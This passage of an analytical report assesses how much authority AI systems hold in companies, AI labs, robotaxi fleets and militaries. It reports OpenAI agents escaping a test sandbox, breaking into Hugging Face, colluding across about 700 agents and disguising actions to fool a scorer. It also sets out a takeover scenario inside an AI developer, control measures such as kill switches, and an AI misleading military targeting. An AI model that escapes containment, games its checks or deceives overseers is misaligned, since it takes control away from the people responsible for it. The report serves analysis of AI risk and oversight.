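An executive who asks a chatbot for a second opinion on a merger and one who lets an AI agent sign supply contracts could both say in a survey that they use AI in major decisions, but only the second has given an AI any authority. One way to tell such cases apart is by what happens if nobody steps in. The AI is advising if nothing happens until a person acts on what it wrote, and deciding if money moves or the company acquires a new contract. By this test, the shop manager Luna was only advising when it recommended dismissing an employee.

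### Seats on boards

The best-known appointments of AI to company boards give it less authority than they seem to. In 2024 IHC, an Abu Dhabi investment company, made an AI system a non-voting observer on its board. In 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced an AI board member that could vote. But on a board of nine, one vote changes the result only if the other eight members split evenly, and managers still have to carry out whatever the board decides. Both appointments were also good publicity for organisations that wanted to look modern.

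Many other companies could not legally copy Samruk-Kazyna. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where section 141 of the General Corporation Law requires every director to be human. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one human director, and requires directors to exercise independent judgement and reasonable care. A British director who simply voted as an AI recommended would probably breach the duty of independent judgement, though this would be hard to prove if she had read the papers and said she agreed.

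The British Act also covers "shadow directors", people whose instructions a board habitually follows. An AI is not legally a person, so it could not be a shadow director. Human directors who habitually followed one would be neglecting their own duties.

These rules limit who may sit on a board much more than what a board may delegate. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, two companies' software can form a contract between them even if no person knew about or reviewed it. The purchasing AI in the refrigerator example could therefore commit its company to thousands of contracts a day without breaking any rule about directors.

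An agent like that has more practical authority than an AI observer in a boardroom, and attracts less attention. Its authority depends on spending limits and approval rules, which managers can loosen one at a time without a public announcement. Competition gives them a reason to do so, despite the losses in trials such as Anthropic's office shop, which are a reason to keep the limits tight.

### The Binance theft

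Anyone who gains control of an AI tool also gains whatever authority its owner gave it. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's investigation, as reported by Futurism, found that the thieves had prepared for months, holding sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

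The tool was useful to people who wanted to steal, so the case isn't evidence about whether AI systems develop bad goals. But it suggests that a position given to an AI can help someone other than the AI's owner. A misaligned AI that was good enough at hacking might similarly take over a position that people had given to a different AI.

It is hard to know how much the tool contributed to the loss. Thieves took large sums from cryptocurrency exchanges long before those exchanges had AI tools, and months of deception might have succeeded without the tool.

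### Inside the AI developers

AI companies have handed much of their own work to AI. It writes most of the code at the leading developers, and Alphabet put its share of new code at Google at 50 percent in 2026. Some of this code trains, tests and monitors the next generation of models.

*My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from early 2026, estimated that AI made research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of the year and about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later. Faster coding does not speed up research by the same amount, however. A discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa, of the AI testing organisation METR, gives a simple limit. Suppose that engineers spend half their time on coding and half on other work, such as choosing what to try, and that each piece of code requires a fixed amount of the other work. If AI makes coding *s* times as fast,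 output rises by this factor:

**1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ s)**

If coding becomes ten times as fast, the overall speedup is about 1.8 times. Even if coding took no time, it would be only 2 times. To go faster than that, a company would have to let AI do some of the other work too, including choosing what to try. This limit gives developers a reason to have AI make decisions as well as write code.

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on staffing, computing power and the performance of models, some of them unreleased. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about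 twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR measured the progress of Anthropic's models with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Progress that used to take a year would take a little over six months at 1.9 times the earlier rate, almost 11 months at 1.1 times and about four months at 2.9 times.

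METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. By that estimate, the rate without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one, rather than 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but much less sure about the 80 percent. It thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers, which leave out a good deal of researchers' daily work.

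Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. It took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free in the work.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public, which makes its judgement easier to trust. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's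 early warning threshold. Five days after that review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

All of these figures measure speed, and an AI can speed up research without controlling it. A model that quickly writes the training program a researcher asked for has not chosen the next model's goals. But someone has to check the program, and participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed most of the silent defects in an agent's code. As AI writes more code, people can read a smaller share of it carefully.

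### Why a developer matters more than a board

An AI that helps build its successors might affect every company that later uses them, while an AI on the board of an ordinary company could damage that company. Helping to build successors also matters for P(misaligned), which most positions hardly change. A drone system with bad goals can misuse its drones, but it doesn't help design the next model. An AI working on training data or safety tests might be able to pass its goals on to a new model, or hide signs that the model has bad ones. If it succeeded, the same fault would appear in many places at once.

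In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who helped to investigate the incident, describes how this might lead to a takeover. In the scenario that Steckler criticised, a group of agents first gains a hidden, lasting foothold inside an AI company. Cotra suggests that the group could then recruit newer models, try to align them with its own interests, and weaken the company's security and monitoring. Each generation would make it easier to hide the next. The agents would not need drones or factories until late in the process.

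This probably wouldn't be easy. AI developers watch their models more closely than most other companies do, and they employ people who expect trouble. Developers also can't yet reliably give a model the goals they want, and a misaligned AI would have the same problem passing on its own goals, at least until it became better at alignment than they are. A plot that lasted several generations of models would also give the company several chances to find it.

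Even so, this position requires much less machinery, and Steckler and Lee thought the need for machinery would hold an AI back. The work is digital, and developers already give their models access to it because they want the models to do it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used access that nobody had meant to give them. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had deliberately weakened their usual refusals and put them in an environment with no direct internet connection. OpenAI (2026) reported soon afterwards that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in supporting software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems because they guessed it might hold solutions to the test. They also used four accounts on other services, one of them to store data.

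Hugging Face did not know at first who was attacking it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous AI system that had moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The system had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services used. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days after the disclosure was published.

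The company had caught the intrusion partly with AI, and then used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. It had to use GLM-5.2 instead, a model that anyone can download and run. This partly supports Cotra's argument that people will come to need AI to defend themselves against AI, at least in computer security.

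OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, although its security team had noticed unusual activity on its own systems, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In RAND's exercise, officials most wanted a quick way to find out who was responsible. In the Hugging Face case, it took days for the public to learn this, even though the victim and the AI's owner were both willing to cooperate.

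Investigators from METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later found that the agents had been far better organised than they first appeared. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found ways to communicate, and about 700 of them worked together on the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board in less than a week. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

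The agents' aim was also stranger than OpenAI's first account suggested. Cotra writes that they had already found a way to get the answer to any task in the test, but believed an automated scorer would check whether they had used the intended method. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators studied, an agent had disguised one action as another. These seemed to be small trials aimed at the scorer, but they would also have misled a human reader.

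Experts disagree about how significant the incident was. Cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the AI had cheated to do what people asked. "It's not gone rogue," he said (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). Cotra felt that, compared with the simpler cheating of six months before, the incident was more than halfway to a full takeover.

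Woodward was speaking in July, before the investigators had published their findings. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack practice targets, but not to deceive the scorer, help one another or break into another company, so they were misaligned by this report's definition. But they were trying to pass a test, and the published accounts don't show that they sought power for its own sake. Cotra's "more than halfway" is an impression, and the remaining steps include those that Steckler and Lee consider hardest.

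The incident is the best real evidence so far that AI can gain access that nobody gave it. It makes the first steps in Karnofsky's and Ord's stories much easier to believe. It provides no such evidence for the later steps, because the agents gained no weapons, factories or political influence, and Hugging Face stopped them and rebuilt the systems they had entered.

OpenAI had given the agents a large amount of computing power, weakened their refusals and set them a task that required hacking. It had also overlooked what the supporting software allowed them to do. A policy against putting AI in charge of companies or weapons would not have prevented the break-in, but a stricter assessment of what a model can reach during a test might have.

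### Taking access back

OpenAI responded by slowing down its AI training. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the break-in and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the most serious level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI had stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. It also moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

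A second escape followed on 20 September. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards, describes how an agent that was supposed to be training offline found a gap in the controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

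OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the arrangements that followed. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, and teams of its strongest models regularly try to break out so that staff can find weaknesses. A central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop it. The output also stops if the control system fails.

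At 35 tokens per second, an AI agent would produce about 315,000 tokens in two and a half hours, which is more than a person's working day of thought by Epoch AI's measure. In 35 seconds it would produce about 1,200, or two to three minutes of thought. But OpenAI has run up to 10,000 agents together on a mathematical problem, and that many agents would do about 50 working days of thought in the 35 seconds before they stopped.

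These measures show that a company can take access back from its AI, at least for a few weeks, though doing so set OpenAI's research back somewhat. OpenAI could do this because the models were still in training and no customers depended on them.

OpenAI also deliberately gives its models wide access after research ends. Employees use a model for real work before its release, and 日本時事新聞 reports that at this stage the model can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. During research it relies mainly on isolation, because it thinks alignment alone cannot yet prevent harm. For internal use it has to rely more on alignment, together with filters and constant monitoring.

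A model must pass tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it before it gets this access. Some of the tests replay records of earlier coding work, so the model should find them harder to recognise as tests than invented scenarios. A model that recognised them and behaved well for that reason would still get the access.

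## Observation: self-driving vehicles and robots in use

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates from the state regulator's data that the company gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, its highest figure there so far.

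The Chinese company Baidu runs a rival service, Apollo Go. It had reached 30 cities by October and covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, according to Baidu's results (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*). Waymo's cars drove about 54 million kilometres that quarter in California alone, though nearly half of that distance was without a passenger. Tesla also runs robotaxis, but it has a much larger presence through millions of customers' cars, many of which can steer themselves while the owner watches the road.

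Humanoid robots are still rare outside factories and laboratories. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 of them in 2025. Simpler machines are far more common. The RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) counts millions of robots in use worldwide, including drones, self-driving cars and household robots, and cites a forecast that companies will ship 2.8 million mobile robots in 2030.

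### Who can command a fleet

The AI in a robotaxi only drives the car. It uses cameras and other sensors to work out what is around the car, predicts how other road users will move, and chooses a path. It doesn't make plans about money, politics or its own future, so it is unlikely to plot a takeover. The danger comes from whoever can command the fleet, who could be a hacker, a government, a dishonest employee or a more general AI with bad goals. Humanoid robots are a partial exception, because some developers now use a general model to plan the robot's actions.

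A robotaxi company can influence its cars in several ways, and they differ greatly in how many cars one command can reach.

| Channel | What it can do | Cars reached by one command |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | Change how the car drives | The whole fleet |
| Fleet instruction | Tell cars to park, or warn them of a power cut | Every car in an area, or the whole fleet |
| Remote assistance | Answer a question from a car that is unsure what to do | One |
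| Remote driving | Move a car directly | One |

Most companies use remote assistance rather than remote driving. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote agents respond to a car's requests for help and that the car can reject their advice. In February, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a special team in the United States could move a stopped car. Tesla told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* inquiry that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

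All seven companies in that inquiry refused to disclose how often their cars need help. The Californian data that Hubbard analysed provide a partial figure for Waymo, whose remote team helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about once every 206 miles. A hijacker who lost the remote agents would therefore soon have cars waiting for help, unless the hijacker had also changed the software so that the cars no longer requested it.

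A self-driving car's ability to reject advice only partly protects against a bad adviser. Markey's office describes a case in which a Waymo car requested help, received a wrong answer and drove past a school bus with its stop sign out. The ability to reject advice does not protect against a malicious software update, because the update can replace the software that accepts or rejects advice.

Software updates can reach far more cars than any robotaxi company owns. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States and used an over-the-air update to change how Autopilot checks that drivers are paying attention. The owners were still the drivers, so few people would have said they had handed their cars to an AI.

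Access to the update process may therefore matter more than the job of driving. A general AI that writes or checks the code sent to a fleet might be able to affect every car without driving any of them. It would still have to get a harmful change past human reviewers, other automated checks and the company's tests. Manufacturers usually sign their updates cryptographically so that cars reject anyone else's, but a signature doesn't protect against a harmful change that the manufacturer has unknowingly approved.

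### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation left nearly a third of San Francisco without power, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. This worked for most of the afternoon. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to arrive faster than the agents could answer, and some cars sat waiting at junctions.

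The February staffing figures, 70 agents for 3,000 cars, show how such a queue can form. Each agent covers about 43 cars. If every car sent a question at once and each answer took 30 seconds (an invented figure), the last car would wait more than 20 minutes.

Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that 829 of its vehicles operated between noon and 11 p.m. in the area affected by San Francisco's December power outage. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96 percent of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and Waymo notes that some were due to ordinary traffic. People had to move the remaining cars by hand. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) puts the number of these cars at more than 60 and describes video of fire engines and buses stuck behind stationary Waymos. According to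 the SFCTA, the city's transport authority, Waymo and city officials agreed that firefighters and police were having to move too many disabled cars.

The trouble came from hundreds of cars applying the same cautious rule to the same problem on the same evening. Nothing was wrong with any single car, since requesting help at a dark junction is sensible and causes little trouble when only one car does it.

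Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company directed the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. The company kept enough control to get its cars off the streets, but only after they had added to the congestion for most of an hour.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests. It can also now send a message to all its cars in a region that the power is out, so they don't have to send a request about each dark traffic light. Both changes should make a repeat of that evening less likely. The regional message also gives Waymo another way to change the behaviour of many cars at once, and an intruder in Waymo's systems might be able to use it too.

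### Wuhan's stranded taxis

A larger failure came on 31 March 2026, when Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 vehicles were affected, Reuters reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police recorded no injuries, though other drivers rear-ended some of the cars.

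*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the fast traffic, and his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) gives the same explanation and adds that the lost connection triggered a safety rule that made the cars stop where they were. Baidu had not published a cause by early September.

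If that explanation is right, an attacker could block traffic just by interrupting the connection, without taking control of any car. But the attacker would have no way to move the hundred stopped cars, so the attack would be useful for little besides causing a traffic jam.

A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June, would require self-driving systems to handle a lost connection safely using only what is on board. This should get cars out of traffic when a network fails. But the more a car can do without a connection, the less people can count on stopping a hijacked car by cutting its connection.

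China also stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles in April and told cities to carry out safety checks, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* reports that some cities later resumed issuing them. In Wuhan, Baidu's cars stayed off the roads for about four months. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) found that they returned in August, mainly in outlying districts with simpler roads.

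This is encouraging evidence that a government can take machines away from an AI when something goes wrong. But Wuhan still had human taxi drivers, buses and a metro. A four-month suspension would be much harder on people in a city that no longer had human drivers, and officials there might accept more risk to avoid one.

### Robots and buses with a way in

Both failures were accidents. Security researchers have also shown that outsiders or a manufacturer can sometimes gain access to machines in ways their owners do not expect.

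In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published details of a flaw in several four-legged and humanoid robots made by Unitree, a leading Chinese manufacturer. The flaw let someone nearby take full control of a robot through the wireless connection that owners use to set it up. An infected robot could also infect other Unitree robots within range. The connection's short range would have slowed any spread, since most robots are not near another of the same make. Unitree replied that it had fixed most of the problems and would send out updates.

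The same year, Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, drove two electric buses into a mine to test them away from outside signals. It found that Yutong, the Chinese manufacturer of one bus, had remote access to that bus for software updates and diagnostics, including access to the system that controls its battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could have used this access to stop the bus. Ruter did not find that Yutong could steer the bus or had ever misused its access. The other bus, an older Dutch one, could not receive updates remotely.

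The buses in the Norwegian test had human drivers, yet a company on another continent could in theory have stopped the Yutong bus. An AI driver would make the consequences worse in one respect, because someone who hacks a self-driving bus may be able to choose where it goes, rather than mostly just stop it as with an ordinary bus.

### RAND's attack on the ports

Vermeer and colleagues consider what could happen if such weaknesses remained once robots were common and AI could do any intellectual task that a person can. They warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from hostile control. This warning depends on the fact that a robot's body stays the same when its software changes. If somebody bought a robot to stack shelves, an enemy with access to its software might use it for anything that its arms and wheels allow.

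In the most detailed scenario, a hostile state or a misaligned AI attacks the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks in the area. Other vehicles block the highways to emergency services, and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work close enough to be in danger, and the attack disrupts a third of the country's container shipping capacity. Repairs are slow because robots have replaced many of the skilled workers and nobody trusts the robots any more.

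The blocked roads are the most believable part, since milder blockages have already happened by accident in San Francisco and Wuhan. The other parts are less believable because the attacker would have to obtain a large quantity of explosives, load them unnoticed, and break into machines from several manufacturers at about the same time. Vermeer and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of this is. Even if it all worked, the attacker would have wrecked two ports without gaining control of them.

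They propose three layers of protection. The bottom layer is design. Robots should fail gently, go somewhere safe when they break down, and have people watching at hazardous moments. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. The top layer is law, which could make manufacturers liable for harm, set standards, and ban the most dangerous combinations of features.

Several of their example rules address the risk of one command reaching many machines. One would keep general AI out of the software that controls robots and use narrower systems instead. Another would let robots accept updates only while parked and plugged in at an authorised charging station. A third would require robots to ignore all wireless signals except those on an encrypted channel for an authorised human controller.

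The charging rule would help less than it seems to against a corrupted update from the manufacturer itself. Robotaxis charge often, so the update could still reach most of a fleet within a day or two. But the cars would be parked when it arrived, and staff might notice something odd in the first few before the rest had installed it. The encrypted channel involves a harder trade-off, because people need it to steer hijacked robots away from danger, but anyone who broke into it would have the kind of access that the rule is meant to prevent.

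A simpler idea is to give each robot only the abilities its job requires. Vermeer and colleagues observe that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. A robot without the computing hardware to run a large AI model is also less useful to a hostile AI, which would have to control it over a network that people could shut down. But companies are investing in humanoids precisely so that one machine can do many jobs.

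Vermeer and colleagues think that the benefits of robots will probably outweigh the risks in most settings, and that existing security practices could deal with much of the danger if companies applied them properly. This judgement, which they do not quantify, seems reasonable for the robots in use today. They are more worried about robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and an on-board general AI. They want governments to act before such robots are common, because changing the designs is cheaper now than after millions of people have bought the robots. They concede that bans would be hard to enforce, since a manufacturer could obey the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose.

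### Could a hijacked fleet hold power?

If a misaligned AI took over all of Waymo's cars, each one could block a road, ram something or trap its passengers for a while. Waymo's electric Jaguars can travel a little over 200 miles on a full battery, or about ten hours at 20 miles an hour, before somebody has to plug them in. The depots need electricity and staff, and the police would know where the depots are. A car cannot change its own tyre, search a building or guard a prisoner. Humanoid robots have hands, but there are few of them, their batteries usually last only a few hours, and AI models were still clumsy with robot arms in the laboratory tests.

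People can also disable the machines. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 firefighters, police officers and other emergency workers to deal with its cars, and it knows of two cases during the power cut in which they took a car out of self-driving mode and moved it. Those cars were standing still, and nobody was using them as weapons. A hijacker might keep the cars moving, or alter the software so that people couldn't disengage them in the usual way, which is a good argument for the physical off switches that some participants in RAND's crisis exercise wanted.

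A hijacker would also control only a small share of vehicles. The United States has more than 280 million registered vehicles, so even a fleet of 20,000 would be fewer than one in 10,000 of them. Privately owned cars that accept remote updates are a larger concern. If a hijacker could make 2 million of them fail at once, the damage would be enormous, and many people might die. People could still recover from such a disaster, because most of the cars would soon be out of power, wrecked or disconnected.

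Whoever controlled today's fleets could therefore cause serious disruption, but could not hold power with the fleets alone. The fleets might still help somebody who had other forces. During a coup, for example, a few hundred cars parked across the right bridges might delay loyal troops for an hour or two. An AI could also threaten disruption to get what it wanted, but the threat would reveal its access, and the company could then start taking the cars off the road.

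Waymo's expansion would make a hijacking more disruptive, but the fleet would still depend on people, since five times as many cars need roughly five times as much charging, cleaning and repair. If companies gave this work to robots as well, a hijacker who controlled both the cars and the robots could keep a fleet running for much longer. People would lose the simplest way to stop it, waiting for the batteries to run down.

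## Observation: military drones, aircraft and command systems

Armed forces own machines that can destroy a city block, which is more damage than a hijacked taxi fleet could do by blocking roads. News reports tend to use "AI warfare" for all military use of AI, which includes three very different kinds of software. Narrow image-recognition software steers a drone in the last seconds of an attack. Other software flies an aircraft or coordinates several of them. General models, like those behind popular chatbots, sort intelligence and suggest targets to commanders.

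Of these systems, only the general models could plausibly form their own plans. As with robotaxis, the main danger from the narrower software is that a person or a more capable AI might misuse it.

### Drones in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine each make millions of uncrewed vehicles a year, according to Steckler's Carnegie study. Most are small flying drones that a pilot steers using a camera on the front. Both armies jam radio signals, so many drones lose contact with their pilots before they reach their targets. Terminal guidance partly solves this problem. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and if the link fails, the software keeps steering towards it.

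A Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells AI guidance modules for about $300 per drone. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, though the strikes are still imprecise. Suppose a drone costs $500 without the module. Using the midpoints of those ranges, an army would spend about $3,300 for each drone that reaches its target without the module and about $1,070 with it. An army short of money and pilots would therefore have a strong reason to buy the module.

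A person still launches the drone and chooses the target, so this kind of drone isn't an autonomous weapon under this report's definition, but nobody can call it back once the link has failed. Every uncrewed system in the war needs at least one pilot, and the head of The Fourth Law himself called talk of drone swarms "overstated" in January 2026.

Losing the link also makes the drone less useful to a hostile AI, which could not send it new orders. Some units connect the drone to its pilot by a long fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam or hijack by radio. Manufacturing is a more serious weakness, because a fault or back door in a popular guidance module could end up in thousands of drones before launch.

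### Jets without pilots

The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly beside its fighters and take orders from their pilots. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, gave a planning figure of 1,000 aircraft, two for each of 200 new fighters and 300 F-35s. Prototypes from General Atomics and Anduril first flew in August and October 2025. RTX and Shield AI each supply the software that flies one of the two prototypes. The Air Force wants a common interface so that it can change suppliers.

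Ground crews fuel, arm and launch these jets. A pilot gives the jet tasks, such as searching an area, and the software works out a route and keeps the jet in formation. Air Force officials have said that a person will authorise any use of weapons. The pilot can order the jet home as long as the data link works.

A fighter pilot with two such jets is responsible for three aircraft. Larger groups would need more automation. Paul Scharre of CNAS led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that armies are divided into squads, platoons and companies because no commander could give orders directly to 10,000 soldiers. He thinks software could coordinate thousands of drones without such a hierarchy, although most of the drones in Ukraine don't cooperate with one another.

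The data link is the weak point in human control of these jets. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to assume that most future operations will have poor connections or none. If a jet needs a pilot's permission to fire, an enemy can disarm it by jamming the link. The Air Force would therefore have a reason to give permission in advance, for example by letting the jet attack any enemy aircraft in a certain area. Doing so would make the jet an autonomous weapon without any change to the aircraft.

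A thousand armed jets would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but they would still need runways, fuel and people to load the missiles. A jet that stopped obeying its pilot would run out of fuel within hours.

### Maven and the war in Iran

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers find and choose targets. It has been in development since 2017 and for most of that time used only computer vision, which picks out objects in images. The Pentagon later added general-purpose AI models, beginning with Anthropic's Claude.

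Steckler quotes an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as saying that staff could process fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once Claude was added. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. The models also helped plan the strikes, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026).

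Officers still approve the strikes, and aircrews or missile units carry them out. But faster processing leaves less time to check each target. Suppose, hypothetically, 50 officers are on duty at all times, each checking one target at a time. They could spend 12 hours on each target at 100 targets a day, 72 minutes at 1,000, and about 14 minutes at 5,000. In the experiment with Python programmers, people who found a hidden defect had spent almost twice as long on the task as people who missed one.

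US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. Maven's reported capacity was about 15 times that, so how it ranked targets may have mattered more than how many it could find. An officer who approves the top 340 decides on each of them, but may never look at the target ranked 2,000th.

Maven depends completely on networks. If they fail, units lose its advice but keep their weapons and can still take orders by radio.

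### Which use gives AI the most leverage?

| | Drone with terminal guidance | Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Maven with a general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who launches | The drone's crew | Ground crew | Aircrews and missile units |
| Who authorises an attack | The pilot, by choosing a target | A pilot or commander | Commanders |
| Who can call it off | The pilot, until the link fails | The pilot, while the link works | Commanders, until a weapon is on its way |
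| Does it need a network? | Not after the pilot has chosen a target | Yes, for new orders | Yes |
| What one fault could affect | Every drone with the same module | Every jet with the same software | Every unit that relies on its advice |

Maven can't fire anything, but it gives an AI the most influence today because it affects what crewed aircraft, ships and missile units do, and no AI controls those directly. It also uses the kind of model that might have unintended goals. A misaligned model in a command system could move a harmless building up the target list, leave out a real threat, or make one country's attack look like another's. Its output would have to be consistent with the other intelligence that officers see.

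A model that can mislead a general has influence rather than control. It might be able to start or prolong a war, but it would still need some way to end up in charge afterward. It would gain much more if armed forces connected the command system directly to uncrewed aircraft, so that the system's top-ranked target was sent to a jet as an order, with no pilot or commander in between.

Foreign Policy predicts that armed forces will adopt AI agents over the next few years for tasks such as logistics, maintenance and offensive hacking. Even a logistics agent would have some control over which units could fight if it decided where fuel and ammunition went.

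CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal service for using general models, reached 1.7 million users in about six months, more than 42 percent of the defence workforce. Those users had built 100,000 custom agents, but the agents may not be able to do very much. An official told DefenseScoop in September that GenAI.mil could not connect to an inbox or be used to build agents, and that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The word "agent" probably has different meanings in the two accounts. A saved set of instructions for summarising documents can do far less than a program that can send messages and place orders.

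### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over who decides what a military AI may do. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) describes the dispute based on a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused.

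Hegseth then declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label that let the Pentagon exclude it from military systems. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

The Pentagon argues that it must be free to use the software it buys for any lawful purpose. Hegseth also warned that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. Anthropic replies that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It says the government punished it for its views.

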